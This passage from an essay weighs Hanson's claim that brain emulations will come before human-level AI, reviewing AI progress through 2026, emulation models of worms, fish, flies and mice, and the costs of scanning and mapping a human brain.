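Mathematics was not on Hanson's list, but many people would have expected it to require real understanding. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In September he had already written that he never again expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Tabarrok quotes the remark in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*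 (2026).

Software has moved quickly too. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need for it. She made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March she thought those for software engineering were already much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes much larger projects that they can often complete when the result is easy to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only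 a little too optimistic.

The most important result for Hanson's argument may be about AI research, since AI that improves AI speeds up the remaining progress. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research problems. The model chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. By their measure, the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

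Many of these successes come from work where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent when graded by hand against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

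Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point with internal figures from two AI companies. He compared the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time in real work with the length that benchmark trends predict. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap was growing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses looser tests, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treats the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work as one of the largest open questions in AGI forecasting.

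These results are good reasons to doubt that AI can already do most jobs, or will within months, but they are much weaker evidence that it will take centuries. A shortfall of 33 times is about five doublings, so even if the length of real tasks that models can complete doubled only once a year, models would reach the level predicted for today in about five years. And a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for professional researchers is far ahead of the 2012 program that described a video correctly about a quarter of the time.

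### Hanson's later views

In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He saw no sign that the AI boom of the time differed from earlier ones.

Hanson addressed the new systems in *Foom Update*, a blog post from May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. The post is mainly about "foom", the idea that a single AI might suddenly improve itself until it outclassed the rest of the world combined. Hanson agreed that models trained on very large datasets were performing impressively on a wide range of tasks, but noted that they were still far from displacing people in any substantial share of their work. He did not see them as "saying much about whether ems or AAGI will appear first", where AAGI means AI with broader and greater abilities than any individual human brain.

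A year later his view had changed little. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply from 2023, quotes him as expecting a transition to much faster economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps as emulations or perhaps in "more alien forms". He also pointed out that impressive demonstrations had made people anxious about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s, and that they had been wrong each time. He has not dropped the em scenario either. The Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson* page lists a talk he gave in 2026 under the title of his book.

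Hanson was right about one of the main causes of recent progress. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of his long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, credits him with seeing that AI would advance when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter far more. The review also says Hanson was probably wrong to think brain emulations were slightly more likely than AI to come first, since AI seemed well on its way while emulations looked as distant as in 2008. It counts this only slightly against him because both men had been very unsure about dates.

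Hanson also misjudged how machines would acquire knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts about the world by hand, and predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc's database well before it could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. But language models learned from ordinary writing first. We don't yet know whether training on raw data will reach human level, but it has gone much further than he expected.

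Hanson's best remaining defence is to measure progress by how much of the economy AI has automated. That share is still small, and extending the trend puts full automation centuries away. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, describe this as a calculation Hanson likes to make. They reject it, although they too doubt that full automation is imminent, and prefer to count the core abilities AI still lacks. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, an analysis of a July 2024 debate, suggests that changing Hanson's mind would require persuading him either that machines will take most jobs sooner than he expects or that he should track a different measure.

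Tracking jobs is sensible, but extrapolating the automated share in a straight line has the same flaw as the survey. An employer whose software does nine-tenths of a job may still need a person for the rest, so employment may not fall much until AI can do the whole job. Hanson also does not apply this method to emulations. Ems fill no jobs today, so a straight line would predict that they never will, yet he expects them to take over most work soon after they become cheap.

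The survey was appealing because it replaced speculation about the future with a record of past progress. Schubert (2026) writes in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that people who insist on solid evidence may once have had good reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time, but he doubts that this caution still favours long timelines. The longest records of measured progress are now those of computing power and model abilities, both of which have been rising fast.

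### What could still hold AI back

Someone who expects ems first now has to explain what would stop conventional AI before it reaches human level. The most obvious obstacle is a shortage of inputs, since the growth Xu and Shulman described cannot last. Speakers in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a discussion from September 2025, said that the computing power used for AI had been growing about fivefold a year and that they expected this growth to slow within two years, partly because large data centres take a long time to build.

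*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. It uses a model of how the length of tasks AI can do depends on computing power, along with OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending up to 2030. It estimates that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029 if computing power had kept growing at its earlier rate, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher standards of reliability. The calculation is mainly illustrative and leaves out the possibility that spending collapses, but a four-year delay would do little to improve emulation's prospects.

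AI progress could stall for longer if the messy work that models still do badly, such as managing a shop or choosing a good research question, depends on something that current training methods cannot supply, however much computing power they use. Researchers would then need a new idea, as Hanson supposed in 1994, and brain scanning could catch up in the meantime. Nothing in the record rules this out. But models would have to keep doing this work badly while researchers tried to improve them with growing help from AI, and enough of the work would have to be paid to make ems worth building. Governments could also stop AI development, even if the technical problems were easy to solve.

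How long AI would have to stall depends on how far off brain emulation is. If it were five years away, a modest setback for AI might be enough. If it is fifty years away, AI would have to stay below human level for decades.

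## What emulations of worms, fish, flies and mice have shown

Nobody can yet test an emulation of a person, so work on smaller animals gives the best evidence of how far off one is. Most of that work has been on the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly and the mouse. The figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who reviewed research on all four in September 2025.

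| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Complete | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Single cells in the top third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the neurons, twice a second |

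Proofreading means correcting the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons through microscope images.

### Forty years with a map of the worm

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome, or wiring map, in 1986, after spending 15 years tracing neurons by hand through printed images of several worms. Decades later, that map alone has not been enough to emulate the worm.

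The map leaves out much of how the worm's neurons affect one another. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate individual neurons and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not connected to. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act in this way. None of the simulations in the 2025 review included them.

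OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that could crawl. Its neurons drove its body but received no feedback from it. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added this feedback. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what it senses next. BAAIWorm represents 136 neurons in fine detail, including 14 types of ion channel, the proteins that control electric current across a cell's membrane. Its builders checked their models of five neurons against electrical recordings of real ones. They then used an optimisation program to adjust the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

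The simulated worm zigzags towards the chemical much as a real one does. When the builders removed its synapses, the network's activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well. The connections clearly matter to the model, but the program could adjust their strengths, so the result does not show that the wiring map alone produces the behaviour. The model also lacks more than half of the neurons, and its synapses stay fixed after fitting, so BAAIWorm cannot learn to approach smells it has met with food, as real worms do. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes whole-brain simulation of the worm as having only recently begun to work, imperfectly and for a few behaviours.

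Other researchers ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. By the researchers' scaling estimate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Recordings without a finished map in zebrafish

Scientists have good recordings of the larval zebrafish's brain but no finished map of it. The larva is transparent, so researchers can watch almost the whole brain at work through a microscope. For the ZAPBench dataset, they recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours. They held its head still and left its tail free while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other scenes.

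The fish recordings used calcium imaging, in which a neuron glows when it is active. This method is roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons in the fish. Voltage imaging is fast enough to catch single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. It has covered a quarter to a third of the brain at about 200 images per second, but so far in only one larval fish.

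The best evidence from zebrafish that wiring predicts function comes from a small part of the brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. Researchers mapped about 3,000 neurons there in one fish and built a simple model in which the strength of each connection depended on the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

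Models of larger parts of the brain rely on recordings instead. simZFish, a model fitted to data on how larvae keep their place in a current, controlled a swimming robot in moving water. Another group trained a network on the ZAPBench recording to predict activity across the whole brain. Its predictions were better one step ahead than further ahead, and extra training on two other fish did not improve them. The ZAPBench team is also mapping the wiring of the fish it recorded, so modellers could build a model of a brain from its wiring and check it against that same brain's activity.

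### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In October 2024 a group called the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires a spike when the charge passes a threshold. The effect of neuron A on neuron B is

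effect = W × (number of synapses from A to B) × (+1 or −1)

The sign depends on whether A's chemical messenger excites or inhibits other neurons, which software had predicted from the microscope images. W is the same for every synapse and is the only number the modellers fitted. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

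Shiu and colleagues then activated other taste neurons in the model, as well as neurons that sense movement of the antennae, and noted which cells responded. They compared these predictions with experiments on living flies, in which researchers recorded neurons' activity, silenced neurons or switched them on with light. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. Shiu and colleagues also learned from the model that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

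This is strong evidence that wiring explains a lot, because the modellers had little freedom to adjust the result. But the tests mostly concerned two well-studied circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae. Unlike many real neurons, the model's neurons are silent until stimulated. The model also leaves out gap junctions, which pass current directly between neurons, and most of the effects of chemicals such as dopamine.

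A second model from 2024 covers part of the fly's visual system. Its builders took the connections from the map but did not know the properties of each cell type, so they trained the network to detect motion in film clips. Without any training on neural recordings, the model's neurons came to respond to movement much as real ones do. The training worked because biologists already knew what this circuit is for, but they have no such description of most of the human cortex.

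### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system as a combination of existing brain and body models.

The system runs in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk faster" or "turn left". The body moves, and its new position determines what it senses next.

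The brain model thus helps to choose what the fly does, while separate code, already trained to imitate how real flies walk, moves its legs. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, control the legs, and Eon's model contains none of them. Eon Systems also chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. The company calls the striking visual activity in its video "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. It also acknowledges that the model largely lacks plasticity and learning, and that the result does not prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

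Press coverage has made it unclear what the accuracy figures measure. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the embodied fly with 91 percent accuracy, but that figure comes from the earlier test of Shiu's model, which had no body, and is the share of predictions about neurons that were correct. Eon's first announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, gives 95 percent, also for the model without a body. Neither figure measures how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

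*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a three-line script could produce much the same video by having the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, similarly argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with built-in control of balance and stepping can turn even random signals into something that looks like walking. The foundation wants researchers to judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches the animal's.

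The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga raised the same concern in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that outsiders could not check because Eon had not published the details. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model or a digital twin. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. The LessWrong essay replies that, by that standard, Shiu's original model was already a partial upload.

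*The digital sphinx*, a March 2026 preprint by University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team, illustrates the problem. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's neural signals into leg movements. The hybrid learned to walk. If a model of a worm's nervous system can make a fly's body walk, then walking is no evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain.

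Reviewers at the journal eLife thought the criticism of Eon was justified but found weaknesses in the experiment. Brunton's team had not tried a worm connectome with shuffled connections, which would have shown whether the wiring mattered. One reviewer noted that real worm circuits produce rhythms, which could be useful for walking. Eon also says it set the link between brain and body by hand, whereas the sphinx relied on a trained network. The experiment therefore shows why a walking fly is weak evidence, but not exactly what Eon's brain model contributes.

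### Testing the wiring against a shuffled copy

Seven months later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the missing kind of test on a fly model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a map of one female's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept the settings of Shiu's model without any training. They compared their model with a shuffled network, in which every neuron kept the same number and types of connections but had different partners.

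The simulated flies had to find 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls in the way. With the real wiring they reached 95 percent of them, and with the shuffled wiring only 18 percent. Flies that wandered at random reached about 7 percent. When the team replayed the leg commands from successful runs but switched off the senses, the flies reached 2 percent. So both the particular pattern of connections and the constant feedback from the senses mattered.

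The model still depended partly on rules the team wrote. One rule converts the firing of leg motor neurons into steps, so the wiring did not have to coordinate the joints of six legs. The rule also adjusts the turns using the output of the mushroom body, a brain region involved in learning about smells, and this relied on earlier research into what that region does. In one test, activating a steering neuron made the model turn away from the side that a real fly would turn towards. *The cyborg fly* (November 2026) found a similar division, in which reflexes survive when engineered parts move the body but coordination needs stand-ins.

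Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose roles were known from experiments, after writing down what would count as success. Seven passed. Pathways generally carried a signal if they supplied at least about 2 percent of the target neuron's input. The team could explain some of the failures. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, for example, excites a leg muscle's motor neuron partly through gap junctions, which are electrical connections that the map leaves out. When the team added this connection by hand, the signal got through.

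The model's sense of smell showed that a model built from a complete map can still be badly wrong. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of the mushroom body's main cells respond to an odour. In the model, 68 percent responded, almost the same cells responded to different odours, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The team fixed this by reducing the effect of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original value. They could recognise the problem and confirm the fix only because other scientists had recorded these cells in living flies.

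Training can hide such faults. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's connectome as the layout of an artificial network and trained it by trial and error to control a simulated body. The body moved stably, and the network needed less training than networks with other layouts. Fly wiring may therefore be a good starting point for a robot's controller, but a network that learned to walk through training is poor evidence of what the wiring does in the fly.

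Better maps will help with some of these problems. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus and others. It was the largest brain map so far, with about 166,700 neurons. Nexithon Technologies reports that only 40 percent of the map's connections have proofread neurons at both ends. The company also reports that more than 8,000 types of neuron match between the male and female brains, while about 500 differ or exist in only one sex. One fly's wiring is thus a fair guide to another's, which makes flies a poor test of whether a copy preserves an individual.

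### Pieces of a mouse

The mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly's, and no one has a complete map of it. The largest finished sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in the living mouse before they sliced the tissue, so they can compare wiring and activity in the same cells. Proofreading is slow, and by January 2025 people had corrected the long output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons.

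Modellers have had to guess most of the connections between neurons. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in the cortex of a rat, a close relative of the mouse. It placed synapses where the branches of neurons came close together, then removed enough of them to match the densities seen in real tissue. The resulting wiring is plausible but doesn't reproduce that of any actual rat. Critics also pointed out that many different combinations of settings can produce similar activity, so a model may match the data even if its settings are wrong.

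The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, ran into this problem with its own model of mouse visual cortex. The model has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its builders adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates, and independent experiments supported some of its predictions about wiring. But when researchers later compared the model with measurements of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, the pattern did not match. They had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas. In *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), the Allen Institute still gives a model of this size, about 230,000 neurons, as its example of what exists for mice.

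Other researchers have had more success at predicting mouse brain activity without modelling the brain's wiring. One group trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films, along with data on their pupils and running speed. The network could then predict how individual neurons would respond to new films. After the group trained the network's shared core on eight mice, they could adapt the network to a new mouse by retraining only the parts that handle inputs and outputs.

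People often call such a model a digital twin. Stanford has a digital twin project for the human brain, which The Transmitter covered in November 2026. Because it too is trained on recordings, it is closer to a simulation than to an emulation. It could become very useful in medicine without reproducing the circuits behind the activity. For someone hoping to make an em, it has the same drawback as a language model trained on a diary, because it lacks whatever the recordings leave out.

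### The neurons nobody has recorded

No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, let alone fast enough to catch every spike. Existing recordings also last only minutes or hours, usually in animals that cannot move their heads. Relying on the wiring map alone can lead to errors such as the fly model's faulty sense of smell.

For worms, fish and flies, better microscopes and more experiments could fill much of this gap. The fly's wiring makes the task easier, because only about 0.01 percent of possible pairs of neurons are directly connected. If the unconnected pairs have little direct influence on each other, researchers can skip them and measure about ten thousand times fewer interactions.

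Microscopes cannot see single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep in a mouse's brain because light scatters too much. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record the whole brain, and the problem is far worse in people. They therefore propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour, and then use those rules to fill in what nobody can record in larger brains. An em would depend on this approach working. Experiments so far are somewhat encouraging, but they also show that the rules have exceptions and that a few exceptions can disrupt an entire brain region.

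### Brains that cannot learn

Most of these models have fixed synapses. A few include changes that last for seconds, such as the temporary weakening of a synapse after heavy use, but lasting memories require changes that persist for longer. A fly with fixed synapses can still look for food, because evolution built that behaviour into its wiring. An em would be much less useful with fixed synapses, because even one of Hanson's spurs, which works for a single day, has to remember in the afternoon what its employer said in the morning.

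Minnick and colleagues took a first step by adding learning to one circuit. In their model, a dopamine signal weakens the synapses between the cells that respond to an odour and the neurons that make the fly approach it. After training, the simulated fly avoided an odour it had previously approached. With the original wiring, however, training on one odour weakened the response to every odour equally. The fly learned about particular odours only after the team corrected the overactive synapses, and even then some of the effect spread to other odours.

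The team could do this because biologists had spent decades working out how the mushroom body learns. The map does not contain the learning rule, so the team wrote it into the model. Each kind of synapse in a human brain may follow its own rules, many of which are still unknown.

A model must also preserve what the original had already learned. The Carboncopies Foundation's tests of a real upload include whether it carries the memories of one particular animal. Researchers could train an animal, scan its brain and see whether the model behaves as if it remembered the training. None of the models described here has been tested this way. They reproduce abilities that nearly every member of the species shares, so they leave open whether a scan can capture the differences between synapses that store a person's knowledge, the question raised by Jones's objection.

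### From a fly to a person

The fly experiments count against the strongest version of Jones's argument, that every useful model of a brain must represent individual molecules. Shiu's model succeeded without representing molecules or the shapes of neurons. For some behaviours, at least, the brain seems to have the scale separation that emulation requires. But most of those behaviours are reflexes or simple searches, in an animal whose neurons biologists can identify by type, silence and switch on. They cannot do such experiments throughout a living person's brain, and they would have far fewer known results to check a model against.

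A human brain is also far larger than a fly's, with about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre, and in 2025 only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons had been fully proofread. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, many neuroscientists think that mapping all of a person's brain circuits and working out what each does is beyond current technology.

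Human-scale computer models already exist, but they do not close this gap. Bradley and Saad mention a simulation of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, that had about 68 billion neurons and ran 600 times slower than a real cerebellum. It shows that a supercomputer can handle a network of that size, but nobody has a wiring map of a human cerebellum to base the simulation on.

A complete fly emulation would make a human one more credible, mainly by showing that scientists can get from a scan to a working brain, but it would not help us much in predicting when a human emulation would arrive. A mouse emulation would be a better guide, because a mouse's brain is built more like ours and is too large for researchers to record the activity of every neuron. If researchers scanned a mouse that had learned a maze and the emulation could find its way through, this would show that an emulation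 can keep an individual's memories even when most of the animal's neurons were never recorded.

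## What scanning and running a human brain would take

Experiments on flies and mice show what brain models can do, but engineers have to estimate what a human one would require. They do this by multiplication, starting from the brain's volume, its number of synapses and the speed of existing machines. Sandberg and Bostrom made such estimates in their 2008 Roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues updated the figures in 2025, and Schons, a member of that team, added costs and dates in his essay. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses their work to calculate how many microscopes and computer chips the job would need.

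PulseAugur, a site that collects AI news, lists the memo's author as djbinder, a LessWrong user name. In a note to readers, the author takes credit for the ideas and for editing the main text, but says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the detailed calculations. Most of these calculations hold up when repeated, but a few do not. The memo takes much of its data from the 2025 report, so it is not an independent check on that report.

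### The 2008 estimate

The Roadmap listed eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain, from abstract modules that each perform a mental task down to single molecules and quantum states. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a network of spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Dividing each neuron into many electrical compartments raised the estimate to 10²², and adding the concentrations of chemicals inside cells raised it to 10²⁵. A model of individual molecules moving at random would need 10⁴³.

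Most of the workshop's participants favoured a level of detail somewhere between spiking networks and chemical concentrations, a range that left the 2008 estimate uncertain by a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that a million-dollar supercomputer would be fast enough for spiking networks in 2019, electrical compartments in 2033 and chemical concentrations in 2044. The 2019 date was too early. Spiking networks would need 10¹⁸ operations per second, which takes about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. AI companies rent these for around $2 an hour each, so a million dollars would pay for less than a day and a half.

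### Two ways to see a synapse

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Mapping which neurons connect requires a microscope that can resolve details of roughly 15 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide. No known method can do this throughout a living brain, so technicians have to preserve a dead one with chemicals and cut it up.

Electron microscopes are the established tool for scanning brain tissue. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals and cut it into sections about 30 nanometres thick. The microscope images each section using electrons that pass through it or bounce back, and software stacks the images into a three-dimensional volume. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such a machine records 100 to 200 million voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, per second,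 allowing for repairs and changes of sample.

1. If each voxel is 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷.
2. At 200 million voxels per second, a microscope that never stops records about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ in a year. A mouse brain would therefore take 80 microscope-years, or four years with twenty machines.
3. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

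The 2025 report projects that twenty machines would take four years to scan a mouse brain. Nobody has done this, although the memo says the machines "took" four years. At the slower rate of 100 million voxels per second, the total for a human brain would double.

The memo estimates that scanning a human brain this way would cost around $100 billion, which may be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these microscopes can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run, and even at $1,000 an hour, 190,000 microscope-years would cost $1.7 trillion. A project that bought thousands of them would presumably pay much less per hour, but no one has tested how much less.

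Expansion microscopy avoids the need for electron microscopes by making the tissue bigger. Technicians embed it in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. The gel swells evenly and stretches the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original length in every direction, so an ordinary light microscope can pick out synapses. Technicians can also identify particular proteins by adding fluorescent antibodies that stick to them. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but can identify only one or two kinds of protein in each section.

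In the best demonstration so far, a method called LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. But LICONN used a standard microscope that wasn't designed for speed. ExA-SPIM, a newer instrument that lights up a whole sheet of tissue at once, records voxels 56 times as fast. Combining the two would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to perhaps $4 billion.

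| Method | Voxels per second | Microscope-years for a human brain | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 200 million | 190,000 | Samples of about a cubic millimetre |
| Expansion microscopy, current optics | 17 million | 900,000 | A thousandth of a cubic millimetre |
| Expansion microscopy, faster optics | 950 million | 16,000 | Nobody has combined the two parts |

The last row matters most to the budget and has the least evidence. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, more than ten times too coarse to trace every neuron. Swelling the tissue further would help, and ExA-SPIM's makers are developing a lens that should reach 50 to 150 nanometres, close to the resolution needed but still too coarse.

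Scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 of these microscopes. The world now makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The parts would cost $0.8 to $1.6 billion. Workers would divide the brain into 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours handling each one. That is 900 to 1,500 full-time jobs, not counting supervision and repairs. This assumes the method works on blocks a millimetre thick, but laboratories usually expand slices 0.05 to 0.07 millimetres thick.

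One of Claude's calculations in the appendix is wrong. It assumes that each block swells to 16 centimetres on a side, so the laboratory must hold 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel at any time. But a one-millimetre cube that grows 16-fold in each direction is 16 millimetres on a side, so the correct volume is about 27 litres, a thousand times less. The mistake overstates the laboratory's size but hardly affects the total cost, which comes mostly from microscopes and labour.

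Storing the images would be hard but possible. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that scanning a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. Compression can already shrink electron microscope images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. That would leave roughly 20 exabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes), which the largest technology companies could store.

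### From images to a wiring diagram

Turning the images into a map takes a great deal of proofreading. For the cubic millimetre of human cortex described earlier, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that pace, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

In 2025 Google Research presented PATHFINDER, a program that pieces together fragments of neurons and rejects combinations that do not look like real cells. It made proofreading 84 times as productive on high-quality images. Even with that improvement, proofreading a human brain would take about 3.6 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.8 million people. Software will have to do almost all the proofreading before anyone can map a whole human brain.

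E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron a barcode. Viruses deliver genes that cause every neuron to make its own combination of marker proteins. Coloured antibodies reveal the combination, so software can match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged. In mice, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with methods that use one colour. This approach has a drawback for making an em, because the viruses have to infect the neurons while the person is still alive. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention for delivery through the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

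The price of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in work on small animals. Mammalian neurons cost more to map because they are larger and have more branches. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. He calculates that to map a whole connectome for a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

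Between 1986 and 2025, the price halved about every five years. At that rate, it would take another 70 years to fall from $100 to one cent. But the decline has not been smooth. PATHFINDER's gain equals more than 30 years of the old trend, though for only one stage of the work.

The estimated time and cost of mapping a brain can change quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. None of these methods has yet worked on a whole mouse brain.

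### The rules by which neurons change

A wiring diagram leaves out the rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change afterwards. The memo calls finding these rules "functionalization."

The difficulty of emulating a brain depends on the timescale. Within milliseconds, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires, and scientists have had good equations for this for decades. Brains also seem to tolerate damage at this level, since people who lose a lot of tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Over minutes and hours, activity strengthens or weakens synapses, and over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. These slower changes depend on chains of chemical reactions, gene activity and the production of new proteins, and scientists understand them much less well.

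The slower rules also seem easy to disturb. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions, and lack of sleep keeps the brain from consolidating what it has learned. The memo predicts that an em with slightly wrong rules would resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but different in mood, personality and ability to learn. Hanson would probably accept such a worker. But wrong rules might also push a model into states that no living brain can enter, and nobody can predict how it would behave then.

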